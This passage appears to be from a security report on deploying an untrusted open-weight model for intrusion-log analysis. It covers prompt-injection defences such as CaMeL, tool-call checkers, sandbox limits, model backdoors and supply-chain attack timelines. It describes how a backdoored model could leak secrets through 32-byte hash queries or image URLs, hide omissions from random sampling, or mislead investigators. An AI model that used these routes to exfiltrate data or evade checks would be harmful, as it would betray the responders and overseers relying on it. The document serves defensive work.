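Even a well-isolated agent can misuse a permitted tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how an attacker's text can cause an agent with permission to send e-mail to send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is meant to prevent this by separating the model that plans the work from the one that reads untrusted material.

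*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system made up of two models, an interpreter and a policy. If an analyst asks the system to isolate the machine named in a security alert, the planning model receives only that request and writes a short program to read the alert, extract the machine's name and cut that machine off from the network. A second model, which has no tools, reads the alert and returns the name. The interpreter runs the program and labels the name as coming from an untrusted source. Before each tool call, the policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

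An instruction in the alert to delete the logs can't add a step to the program, but it can still change the machine name the program uses, so the policy might require a person to confirm any machine name that came from an alert. CaMeLoT also checks the whole program before it starts. If the rules require approval before isolating a machine and the program has no approval step, the planner has to fix the program before any tool runs.

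CaMeL resists prompt injection very well. *CapLite* (2026) reports that 20 of 13,935 attacks (0.14 per cent) succeeded in tests with small models. This resistance depends on CaMeL's policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, the system blocked every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

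CaMeL can greatly reduce the number of tasks a model completes and make it much slower. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 30 per cent of ordinary tasks. In *ToolFence* (2026), the average task took 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 without it. The corresponding times in *AttriGuard* (2026) were 165 and 11 seconds for one model, and 105 and 14 for another. All three papers promote competing defences, but each reports a large loss of either speed or completed tasks with CaMeL.

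Setup also requires someone to describe the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes its program before seeing any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found these descriptions necessary for reasonable performance, though writing them takes modest effort and only has to be done once for a given set of tools.

CaMeL also depends on a trustworthy planner. If an untrusted model writes the program, a backdoor in that model can add a harmful step. The untrusted model should therefore be the reader, and a trusted model or a person should write the program. This might have suited Hugging Face, because a hosted model could have planned the work without seeing the attack code that had triggered its safety filters.

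### Checking each tool call

The team can also inspect each command before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built such a checker and tested it on SilentCall's payload. A classifier with 66 million weights labels each call safe, warning or critical, based on the call alone. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The recommended version uses Qwen3.5-2B, which a team can run itself.

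The researchers tested the checker on 10,007 shell commands. It caught every payload and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of the legitimate calls, with an average delay of 520 milliseconds per call. At 2,000 legitimate calls a day, it would raise about 35 false alarms. The classifier alone took 4 milliseconds and also caught every payload, but it would have raised 327 false alarms a day. Using GPT-5-nano as the second model cut the false-alarm rate to 0.67 per cent, or 13 a day. However, it also raised the average delay to two seconds and sent the conversations to an outside provider.

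The delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use. The published rates imply that about a third of the test calls were payloads, and all of those payloads went to the slower model. If every call were harmless, only about 16 per cent would go to the slower model, and the average delay would be roughly 200 milliseconds.

The detection result is harder to generalise because every malicious call in the test used the same payload. The classifier had not seen that payload in training, which is encouraging, but an attacker could disguise a theft as part of the requested work. False alarms may also be more common in incident analysis, where legitimate commands often contain pieces of attack code. The checker is useful, but the team still needs limits that would make a missed command harmless.

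### How long each limit takes to set up

These time estimates are for an engineer who already knows the tools. Preparing and testing a machine image before an incident would shorten most of them.

| Limit | Set-up time | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Container with restricted permissions | Under an hour | Attacks on the shared kernel |
| gVisor | 1 to 3 hours | Attacks on gVisor itself |
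| Micro-VM without a network card | Half a day, or minutes with a prepared image | Attacks on the virtual-machine software |
| Outbound allow-list | 1 to 4 hours | Data sent to an approved service |
| Read-only copy | The time needed to copy the data | False or incomplete findings |
| Credential broker | Half a day to 2 days | Misuse of an approved service |
| Human approval for irreversible acts | About an hour | Acts that a tired or misled person approves |
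| CaMeL | Several days or more | False information passed to an approved action |
| Tool-call checker | Half a day | Unfamiliar or well-disguised payloads |

A team with only a few hours can combine a read-only copy, an isolated machine and human approval. If the team cuts off the network completely, it won't need an allow-list and probably won't need a broker.

### A design for analysing intrusion logs

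Hugging Face used its analysis agents to reconstruct the timeline of the attack, extract signs of compromise, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. A model can do all of this with a copy of the log. Under Meta's rule, the job already has property A, because an attacker wrote part of the log, and property B, because the log contains secrets. The design therefore has to exclude property C, the ability to change state or communicate externally.

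Before the model starts, staff revoke every credential they know the attacker took, so the log entries containing them are of little use to anyone who steals them again. A trusted program copies the log to a read-only disk, records its hash and attaches the disk to a micro-VM without a network card. At first the model has tools only for searching and reading that copy. The model server can answer requests from the analysis software but can't open connections of its own.

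The model's findings leave the machine as plain text. The program that displays them must not load images or links automatically, because the model could put a stolen password in an image's web address, and fetching the image would send the password to an attacker. The machine also contains fake credentials like those in the spot check.

With this set-up, the main danger is that the model misleads the investigators. Each additional permission should meet its own conditions.

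| Added permission | What must be true first |
|---|---|
| Run scripts on the copy to decode data | The model passed the spot check; every attempt to connect out from the sandbox failed; scripts have limits on time, memory and disk space |
| Add findings to the case file | The model can add entries but not change or delete them; a person reads each entry before anyone acts on it |
| Look up suspicious files in an outside database | A trusted program chooses and sends the queries; only that database is reachable |
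| Check whether a recovered credential still works | A broker makes the check and returns only yes or no; its own access is read-only and short-lived |
| Revoke a credential or isolate a machine | A named person approves each action after seeing the evidence and likely effects; staff know how to restore service |

The team will probably need to let the model run scripts before adding any other ability, since the Hugging Face attacker had scrambled and compressed the stolen data. Running scripts also gives the model its best chance to attack the sandbox, so the team has to test the isolation before allowing it.

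Outside lookups are riskier than they look because the model could hide stolen data in the queries. Security databases often identify a file by its SHA-256 hash, which is 32 bytes long. If the model could write the hash itself, it could send 32 bytes of stolen data in each query, so a 40-character password would take only two queries. A trusted program should instead calculate the hashes from files already in evidence. The model could then request a lookup by file number without writing any part of the query.

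An administrator credential does not belong on the list. None of the tests described so far could justify giving one to an untrusted model, and the work doesn't require it. If the model recommends revoking a token, a person or a narrow program can revoke it using their own credential.

OpenAI recommends documenting credible failures before expanding an agent's access, and prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones. For this job, each added permission could expire at the end of the shift. When the analysis ends, staff should stop the model, revoke any broker access, confirm that the old tokens no longer work, save the virtual machine's external logs, and then destroy the machine.

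### Harm through the people who use the output

A model with no permission to change anything can still mislead someone who has that permission. It might name the wrong machine as the source of the problem, describe a stolen credential as harmless, or recommend a repair script that gives the attacker a new way in. If an administrator runs that script, it runs with the administrator's permissions, and the restrictions on the model don't apply.

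False findings can also come from false evidence. The security training organisation SANS warns that an AI attacker "leaves behind evidence it partly invented", which an honest model may report as fact. If the model has to cite the exact log entry for every finding, a simple program can confirm that the entry exists, but someone still has to check whether the event it describes happened. For an important claim, investigators should look for a second record from a system the attacker didn't control.

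Omissions are harder to catch by sampling. A random sample of 300 entries from the Hugging Face log would contain, on average, about one of the 56 actions that carried data out. If the model had hidden five of them, the sample would have only an 8 per cent chance of including any of the five. The spot-check entries with known answers test ordinary reliability better, but they won't expose a model that recognises and conceals a particular attacker's work.

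Because the model may omit credentials from its list, the safest response is to rely less on the model. A team can revoke every credential that the compromised machines could reach, whether or not the model listed it. Hugging Face began a wider precautionary replacement of secrets after revoking the affected ones. Revoking them all is more disruptive, but it greatly reduces the harm from any the model missed.

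A second person should read any code or commands from the model, and the team should run them on a disposable copy of the system before using them in production. Changes to login rules, backups and automatic deployment need the closest review, because a few altered lines there can give an attacker lasting access. If nobody has time to understand a proposed script, staff should make a smaller change they do understand, such as disconnecting the affected machine.

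## What software supply-chain attacks show about time to detection

Limits on access have to last as long as a fault might stay hidden. Researchers created all the backdoors in model weights described so far and knew where to look for them, so these cases don't show how long a real one would stay hidden. Ordinary software has a longer history of supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a program before it reaches its users. Investigators can often work out afterwards when the harmful code was added, when users received it and who noticed it.

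### Four attacks and how people found them

| Target | Harmful code inserted | Reached users | Discovered | Time from release to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion | 20 February 2020 | March 2020 | 12 December 2020 | About nine months |
| XZ Utils | 23 February 2024 | 24 February 2024 | 28 March 2024 | About five weeks |
| npm packages (Shai-Hulud, first wave) | 14 September 2025 | The same day | 15 September 2025 | About a day |
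| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | The same day | The same day | 1 hour 19 minutes |

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders working for Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company. Krebs on Security (2021) dates the first break-in to 4 September 2019 and reports that an October update carried the intruders' test code to customers. The audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2022) puts the start of the breach as early as January 2019. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) describes how the intruders' program replaced one source file while SolarWinds was building Orion, which added a backdoor called SUNBURST to the finished product. SolarWinds then signed it as usual.

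The SUNBURST backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks after installation. About 18,000 customers received it, but the intruders exploited only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. SolarWinds's published timeline shows that the intruders removed their code from the company's systems in June 2020, still undetected. In December, 296 days after the intruders inserted the backdoor, FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, found it while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools.

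XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in October 2021 and spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's only maintainer. Jia Tan then hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public source repository. The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on a machine through SSH, the standard remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. The tampered version had reached test editions of several Linux distributions but not Debian's stable release.

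Shai-Hulud was a worm, or self-spreading program, that attacked npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole the credentials on the machine and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. According to Cloudsmith's *Your upstream is not your friend*, a second wave in November 2025 ran its code before installation finished. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports more than 1,000 infected packages across the two waves and about 25,000 exposed GitHub repositories. The worm posted stolen credentials in public repositories, where researchers could find them with a simple search.

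LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to many AI providers in the same way. Attackers obtained a publishing token through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, and uploaded two versions of the package that stole credentials. FutureSearch, which reported the attack, had received one of them through a plugin in the code editor Cursor. A bug in the malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that nobody would have noticed so soon if the attackers had written better code.

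The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, puts the time from the upload of the bad LiteLLM versions to their quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI controls the downloads. Users downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times.

The people who discovered SUNBURST, the XZ backdoor and the LiteLLM malware all had the harmful code running on their own machines. None of them found it by checking the software before installation.

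### How long malicious packages stay available

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) studied 174 malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019. The packages were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them, with a median of 67 days and a maximum of 1,216.

Newer figures are much lower. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time stayed up longer than two and a half days.

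Detection has probably improved, but the two studies can't show by how much because they cover different attacks. In the older collection, 61 per cent of the packages had names resembling that of a popular package, to catch people who mistyped it. Such a package may have few users. Santos-Grueiro studied takeovers of packages that many people already used, so a bad release reached thousands of machines at once.

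PyPI (2025) handled 66 per cent of that year's malware reports within four hours of receiving them and 92 per cent within a day, and the slowest took four days. Those times exclude the period before anyone reported the malware, which can be much longer. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. It was downloaded 37,100 times, or about 28 times a day, while the malicious LiteLLM versions were downloaded nearly 800 times a minute.

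All these studies cover only attacks that someone has found, so they understate how long hidden code can last. Exposure can also continue after discovery. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that a public download service for the Go programming language could still supply malicious modules after their GitHub repositories had disappeared. A company's internal mirror can likewise keep supplying a model after a hub has removed it.

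### Noisy attacks and patient ones

Shai-Hulud and the LiteLLM malware acted on every machine they reached, as soon as they could. This gave many people a chance to notice and gave automated scanners familiar behaviour to look for. Attackers also often reuse code. Ohm and colleagues linked 157 of their 174 packages to at least one other by shared code or a direct dependency.

Even an easily noticed attack has to reach many victims before someone reports it. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, roughly one for every 9,000 downloads, even though the malware was crashing machines. At that rate, about 27,000 downloads would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one report. If only 110 organisations had been affected, roughly the number the SolarWinds intruders exploited, the chance would have been about 1 per cent. The comparison is crude because many downloads are automatic and a large organisation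 has more opportunities to notice an intruder. It still helps explain why an attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose only a few targets.

Quiet attacks on accidental flaws can also last for months. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 flaws that attackers exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted 30 months. Flaws that produce no visible harm can survive even longer. In *Original Sin of npm* (2026), the median time from the release of a vulnerable npm package to publication of the flaw was about 71 months.

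A backdoor planted in a model could belong to either group, depending on its trigger. A popular agent with SilentCall's date trigger would have tried to steal credentials from many users in 2026, and someone with good network logs would probably have noticed within days. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase would be more like the one in XZ, which only someone with the attacker's key could activate. Only people who received the phrase would have any chance of seeing the payload, no matter how many downloaded the model.

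A model with a backdoor in its weights might be harder to discover than the XZ backdoor, which Freund found after noticing the extra time its code took to run. Changing a model's weights doesn't add calculations, so an altered model can run exactly as fast as the original until its trigger appears. A payload that makes an extra tool call takes time and leaves a log entry, but only when it fires.

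### Waiting before adopting a new release

In November 2025, William Woodruff, an engineer who has worked on PyPI's security, proposed that developers wait several days before adopting any new release. Woodruff argued that attackers may prepare for weeks or months, but defenders usually catch them within hours or days of publishing the malicious version. Eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined were caught less than a week after publication. A 14-day wait would have stopped all ten except XZ, which took five weeks to discover.

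Santos-Grueiro's larger sample gives similar results. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. At least four attacks appear in both samples, so the studies aren't fully independent, but in both, most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first day or two.

Software tools have quickly adopted the idea of waiting before updating to a new release. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies (the outside packages that a program needs), now waits three days by default. Snyk, a security company, waits 21 days before proposing automatic upgrades. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that seven days was the most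 common choice in popular projects, making up 64.3 per cent of the general delays set. Many companies still move faster. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) describes a study by the company in which half of the organisations used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

Critics object that waiting works only if somebody else examines the release first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. It proposes that the registry hold each new release in a queue so that scanners and volunteers can examine it before the public can install it. Debian already does something similar by making packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. The XZ backdoor reached the testing edition despite that wait, but it did not get through Debian's much slower process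 for stable releases.

The free-rider objection is weaker when scanners can recognise an attack without installing the package. Attackers took over another Python package, telnyx, in the same campaign as LiteLLM, and PyPI quarantined it automatically after reports from trusted researchers. But when scanners miss an attack, someone still has to run the code and notice a problem, so if everyone waited seven days, the attack might be discovered seven days later.

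*On dependency cooldowns* (2025) adds that past attackers expected their targets to update quickly, so we can't infer from their attacks how well waiting would work once it became common. An attacker could make malware sit idle for two weeks, as SUNBURST did, or describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix.

Waiting to install updates also delays genuine fixes. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites an analysis of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, in which the average time to exploitation was five days. A seven-day wait could therefore leave a system open to attack while a fix was available. Dependabot avoids this by exempting security updates from the wait. A team making such an exception should confirm the flaw from a source other than the package's own release notes, since whoever controls the package can write those.

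The same arguments apply to models. NVIDIA's copy of GLM-5.2 had been public for 18 days when the attacker made its last recorded move at Hugging Face, so it would have passed either of Woodruff's waiting periods. Those 18 days are useful evidence against malicious loading code, which scanners and early users have a reasonable chance of finding, but very weak evidence against a secret trigger.

A waiting period should also start from the latest change to the files. The poisoned chat templates on Hugging Face in November 2026 replaced clean ones four days after the account created its repositories, and the hub disabled them within another three days. A five-day wait would have kept the poisoned templates out only if it started from the replacement. Dependabot has a similar weakness with GitHub Actions, small programs that automate software builds. It starts the wait from the date of the underlying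 code change, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes immediately.

### Trusting trust and rebuilding from source

Reading source code isn't enough to establish what a program does, because computers run a version translated by another program, the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture how a compiler could hide a backdoor.

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source so that it inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.
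2. The attacker adds a second change, which inserts both changes whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself.
3. The attacker builds this compiler, then restores the original, clean source.

Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will now find nothing wrong. But if they rebuild the compiler from clean source using the infected one, the new compiler will be infected too. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not create themselves, however carefully they inspect its source.

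Reproducible builds solve an easier problem. Developers remove accidental differences, such as timestamps, so that the same source and tools produce identical files. Several people can then build the program separately and compare hashes. If one build server has been compromised, its file won't match the others. This could have exposed SUNBURST, since the intruders changed Orion only during the build. But SolarWinds kept its source private, so only the company or someone it trusted could have made the comparison.

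Reproducible builds would have missed the XZ backdoor if everyone had built from the release archive, because the archive contained the harmful script. To catch it, they would have had to compare the archive with the public repository first. A similar comparison showed a warning sign in the LiteLLM attack, where the project's GitHub page had no release matching the malicious version. Reproducible builds also can't expose Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same infected compiler, because all their builds will match.

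David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling can expose it. Call the suspect compiler A and its source code s. The tester also needs an unrelated compiler T, which can be slow or old but must not contain the same attack. The tester compiles the source twice:

B = T(s)

C = B(s)

B is the suspect compiler as built by T. Its file will differ from A's because T translates code differently, but it should behave as the source describes. When B compiles the same source, the result, C, should therefore be bit-for-bit identical to what an untampered A produces when it compiles its own source. If A contains Thompson's attack, C won't match A, because neither s nor T contains the attack.

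Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check the source for a backdoor. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a build that isn't fully reproducible.

### Where the comparison with models fails

A model's training data and code are the closest thing it has to source code, and publishers often withhold them. Even when they are public, no one can read all the data, and reading it might not reveal what a model would learn. Thompson's compiler attack left no sign in the source code. The evidence that a model was poisoned may be in its training data, in 250 documents among millions, but a reviewer would have to recognise them.

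Repeating the training also takes a lot of computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens therefore needs about 2 × 10²² operations. If each processor does 400 trillion useful operations a second, that takes about 14,000 processor-hours, or ten weeks on a machine with eight processors. A leading model can need hundreds or thousands of times as much computation.

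Retraining the model probably wouldn't produce identical weights, even if nobody had tampered with it. Processors add long lists of numbers in varying order, which changes how the totals are rounded, and those tiny differences grow during training. Tan and colleagues note that AI development is not deterministic in the way that reproducible software builds are. A different hash would therefore not be evidence of tampering. Even a perfectly repeatable run would not reveal poisoned data, because it would reproduce the backdoor, just as rebuilding XZ from its release archive would have done.

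Diverse double-compiling has no equivalent for the same reason. A second laboratory could train a model from the same data with different software, but it would have no exact result to compare. It could compare the two models' behaviour, but it would still have to find the trigger.

Quantisation is a partial exception because it takes far less computing than training, and someone else may be able to repeat it exactly if the maker publishes the tool, settings and any sample data. A match would show that the copy came from the stated original, but not that the original was safe.

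| Part of the deployment | Can outsiders inspect or rebuild it? | What a waiting period can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server, agent tools and their dependencies | Usually, if they are open source | Most noisy attacks |
| Loading code and chat template | Yes, by reading them | Malicious code or instructions that someone has reported |
| Quantised copy | Sometimes, from the original and a full recipe | Obvious loss of quality |
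| Trained weights | No practical way | Backdoors with common triggers |

The comparison with ordinary software applies most directly to the software around the weights. A team can spend days checking a model and then install the latest version of a package like LiteLLM on the machine that holds its credentials. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version. It recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package so that a new installation can't silently bring in different code. Security tools need the same care. Tan and colleagues list Trivy among the tools for checking AI systems, and a compromise of Trivy led to the theft of LiteLLM's publishing token.

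Signatures have the same limits for ordinary software as for models. SolarWinds itself signed the SUNBURST backdoor, and Santos-Grueiro also counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own approved release systems. Checks also commonly reject legitimate releases. One rule, which rejected releases with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones, blocked a real security fix for semver, a very popular package, because a maintainer had published it by hand.

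### Acting before the checks are complete

Security teams often have to act before they know what has happened. On 13 December 2020, the day FireEye published its findings, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive ordering federal civilian agencies to disconnect or power down affected versions of Orion immediately. They didn't first have to prove that an intruder had used their copy. Agencies lost a tool for monitoring their networks, but they could reverse that later, unlike the theft of data.

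Emergency patching instead requires agencies to install new code quickly. A November 2021 CISA directive normally gave them two weeks to fix newly identified flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. A patch can contain mistakes, and two weeks isn't long enough to test it in every situation. Agencies accept that risk because leaving the flaw open is more dangerous. They can reduce the risk by trying the patch on a few machines first and keeping a way to restore the old version.

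The urgency of an incident doesn't justify the same shortcut with an untrusted model. A patch closes a known hole in a running system, but giving a model a credential creates a new risk. If doubts arise after deployment, CISA's Orion order is the better precedent, and the team can disconnect the model before investigating.

Under NIST's risk management framework, a senior government official can authorise a system for use despite known weaknesses. The official accepts the remaining risk in writing, and the system's owner keeps a list of the weaknesses with a deadline for fixing each one. An authorisation can have conditions and an end date. The framework also allows an interim authorisation to test, which lets a system handle real data for a limited time to see how it performs.

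Until 2024, a board of officials from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration could review a cloud service once and give it a provisional authorisation. This saved other agencies from repeating the whole review, but each still had to decide whether the service was safe enough for its own data and purpose. A published evaluation of an open-weight model can be used in the same way.

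A provisional authorisation for a model could name the exact files, the job, the permissions, the unfinished checks, the date on which access ends and the official who accepted the risk. Most items on a normal list of weaknesses have a known remedy, such as installing a missing patch. "Confirm that the weights contain no backdoor" doesn't belong on such a list because no one knows how to complete it. The official has to either accept that risk for as long as the model is in use or refuse any permission that would let a hidden backdoor do too much damage.

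## What can be established in hours, days and weeks

How much a provisional authorisation can safely allow depends on which checks the team has had time to finish. In an invented example, a security team responding to an intrusion wants an open-weight model to search a log of about 17,600 attacker actions for stolen credentials. Hosted models have refused the work, so the team has chosen NVIDIA's 459-gigabyte copy of GLM-5.2 and has a clean machine that can run it. The computing times below assume the same connection, disks and test speeds as the earlier calculations, and the times for people's work are estimates.

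### Four hours

The download takes about an hour, and the rest of the team can use that time to build the sandbox and write the test.

| Time | Who | Work, in order | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–1:30 | Platform engineer | Download the files; check hashes and any signature; reject pickle; compare the chat template; load with remote code off | Which files it has, and that loading them is very unlikely to have run hidden code |
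| 0:00–1:30 | Security engineer | Copy the log to a read-only disk; build a sandbox with no network; try to connect out of it | Whether the obvious routes out are closed |
| 0:00–1:30 | Analyst | Write an invented log with known answers; set the pass mark | Nothing yet |
| 1:30–2:30 | Analyst | Do 150 runs at the production temperature and 150 at a temperature of 2, with fake credentials in reach | How often the model fails at this job |
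| 1:30–2:30 | Platform engineer | Run the recitation step of Microsoft's scanner and read the recurring strings | Whether the model recites an obvious trigger |
| 2:30–3:30 | Analyst and security engineer | Review failures and the sandbox log | Whether any failure looks deliberate or reckless |
| 3:30–4:00 | Incident lead | Read the list of open risks; grant or refuse access | |

If none of the 150 runs at the production temperature fails, the failure rate is probably below 2 per cent, but the whole log could still contain about 350 errors. The runs at higher temperatures have a 95 per cent chance of revealing a SilentCall-style leak that occurs on 2 per cent of prompts. A team that falls behind should do fewer runs but keep the sandbox tests, because the limits on access depend on the sandbox.

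The incident lead can then let the model search and read the copy until the end of the shift. The model can also run scripts if the sandbox is a micro-VM, but not if it is a container. Nobody has yet compared NVIDIA's copy with the original or checked the model's findings against a person's. A backdoor with a secret trigger could also still be present.

### Three days

The model can start work after four hours, while the team continues with the slower checks. On the first day, the security engineer moves the analysis into a micro-VM, if it isn't in one already, and repeats the escape tests. The platform engineer downloads Z.ai's FP8 release, which takes under two hours. At about one byte per weight, it is some 750 gigabytes. The team then runs the same tasks on both versions to see whether NVIDIA's copy performs as well as the official release, which requires a second machine with more memory.

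The analyst leaves a longer spot check running overnight. Its 3,000 runs take ten hours, and a clean result lowers the bound to 0.1 per cent, or about 18 errors in the log. These runs should vary the date, user, organisation and length of input.

On the second day, a machine-learning engineer sets up the rest of Microsoft's scanner and writes a test for unexpected tool calls. No one has published a detection rate for a model this large, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Meanwhile, the analyst follows the University of Oxford's recommendation to search vulnerability and incident databases for the model's family and provider as well as its exact name, and to look for unexplained recent changes to the weights.

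On the third day, a responder who hasn't seen the model's findings lists by hand every credential exposed on one compromised machine. Comparing this list with the model's is a better test for omissions than checking a random sample of the log. If the lists match, the incident lead can let the model add findings to the case file, then allow controlled lookups and yes-or-no checks of recovered credentials. Each new permission should have its own conditions and expire after a day.

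### Six weeks

The intruder at Hugging Face was active for about four days, so a six-week review would prepare the team for the next incident. The team can start by reconsidering its choice of model. Under Oxford's checklist, users should not proceed if they can't trace where a model came from and what it was trained on. NVIDIA's copy of GLM-5.2 fails that test because its training data is undisclosed. A team with four hours may have to use the model anyway, against Oxford's advice, and record the failure and set tighter limits to compensate. With six weeks, the team can also try a better-documented model, such as IBM's Granite, and measure how much worse it does on the job.

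In the second and third weeks, the team makes its own quantised copy of the developer's signed original and tests it. If the candidate is someone else's fine-tune of a public base model, the team can also train clean fine-tunes for comparison. In the fourth and fifth weeks, outside testers write log entries meant to hijack the model and keep adjusting them until one works or time runs out. Staff also rehearse with logs from an old incident. The last week is for fixing problems, signing the approved files and storing them.

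| | Four hours | Three days | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three specialists and the incident lead | The same, plus a machine-learning engineer and a second responder | A small project team, outside testers and a named risk owner |
| Clean runs and upper bound on failures | 150 runs, 2% | 3,000 runs, 0.1% | 3,000 runs, 0.1%, plus rehearsals on old incidents |
| Main evidence | Files identified; sandbox holds against basic tests | Copy matches the official release on this job; findings match a person's for one machine | Copy made in-house; results against determined hijackers |
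| Still open | Secret triggers; faithfulness of the copy; omissions | Secret triggers; omissions elsewhere in the log | Secret triggers, including any from the original training |
| Access | Read and search a copy; run scripts in a micro-VM | Also add findings, request controlled lookups and check credentials through a broker | Standing approval for the same work; may propose changes for a person to carry out |
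| Expires | At the end of the shift | Daily | Quarterly, or when any file changes |

### How a clean scan changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a clean scan in one line. If d is the scan's detection rate across all plausible backdoors and f its false-positive rate, then

odds after a clean scan = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a detection rate of 88 per cent. At that rate, and with no false alarms, a clean scan cuts an assumed 1 per cent chance of a backdoor to 0.12 per cent. If the scan cannot detect half of plausible backdoors, the detection rate falls to 44 per cent and a clean scan cuts the chance only to 0.56 per cent.

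If a scan can detect only half of backdoors, more scanning of the same kind soon stops helping. Even if the scan caught every backdoor it was built to find, the chance that the model has a backdoor would still be about 0.5 per cent, because the other half would go undetected.

The starting figure of 1 per cent is an assumption, since nobody has counted how many published models have backdoors. A team that starts at 10 per cent would end at 5.9 per cent after the half-blind scan.

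An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate (d/f). With a detection rate of 88 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, an alarm would raise the chance of a backdoor from 1 to 15 per cent. If the false-positive rate were 21 per cent, the highest plausible rate given Microsoft's test of 13 clean models, the chance would rise only to 4 per cent. Either probability justifies pausing deployment while the team tests the recovered string.

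### Checks compared with limits on access

The money figures here are invented. Suppose a backdoor would cost the organisation $50 million if the model had full access and $2 million if it had restricted access. With a 1 per cent chance of a backdoor, the expected loss is $500,000 with full access and $20,000 with restricted access. Scanning the model first and giving it full access only if it passes still leaves an expected loss of $280,000, if half of plausible backdoors are invisible to the scan.

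The probability of a backdoor doesn't affect whether restriction or the scan is better, because it multiplies both results. Restriction leaves 4 per cent of the original loss (2 divided by 50), and the scan leaves 56 per cent. Even if every plausible backdoor were of a kind the scan can detect, the scan would leave 12 per cent. The scan would do better on this measure only if it caught more than 96 per cent of all plausible backdoors, or if the restrictions were much weaker.

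Delay can change the ordering, because an intruder may do more damage while the team prepares. The full calculation is

expected cost = p × (1 − d) × L + c × h

where p is the chance of a backdoor, L the loss it would cause, c the cost of an hour's delay and h the hours spent. Suppose an hour costs $10,000, the restrictions take three hours to set up and the scan takes eight. For the options without a scan, d is zero.

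| Assumption changed | Full access at once | Scan, then full access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $360,000 | $50,000 |
| The scan can see every plausible backdoor | $500,000 | $140,000 | $50,000 |
| A backdoor costs $20 million despite the restrictions | $500,000 | $360,000 | $230,000 |
| Restrictions cost 30 hours in set-up and slower work | $500,000 | $360,000 | $320,000 |
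| An hour's delay costs $200,000 | $500,000 | $1,880,000 | $620,000 |
| The chance of a backdoor is 0.01% | $5,000 | $82,800 | $30,200 |

Restriction is the better choice in the first four rows but not in the last two, where delay is very expensive or a backdoor very unlikely. Neither exception justifies giving a log-analysis model full access, because the job doesn't need it. The table counts only backdoors, but restrictions also reduce the harm from recklessness and from hostile text in the log, both of which are more likely than a backdoor in this job. An organisation that couldn't survive a $50 million loss should favour restriction even more strongly than the averages alone would justify.

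Once the restrictions are in place, the scan would reduce the expected loss from $20,000 to $11,200. Waiting eight hours for that $8,800 reduction would cost $80,000. The team should therefore let the restricted model start work and run the scan at the same time.

### What more time buys

Extra weeks are most useful when the team spends them making something it couldn't make during an incident, such as clean reference models. These are reusable, and several methods for searching weights depend on them. But they help only when the suspect model is a modified version of one the team already has, so six more weeks would not make them useful for checking Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2.

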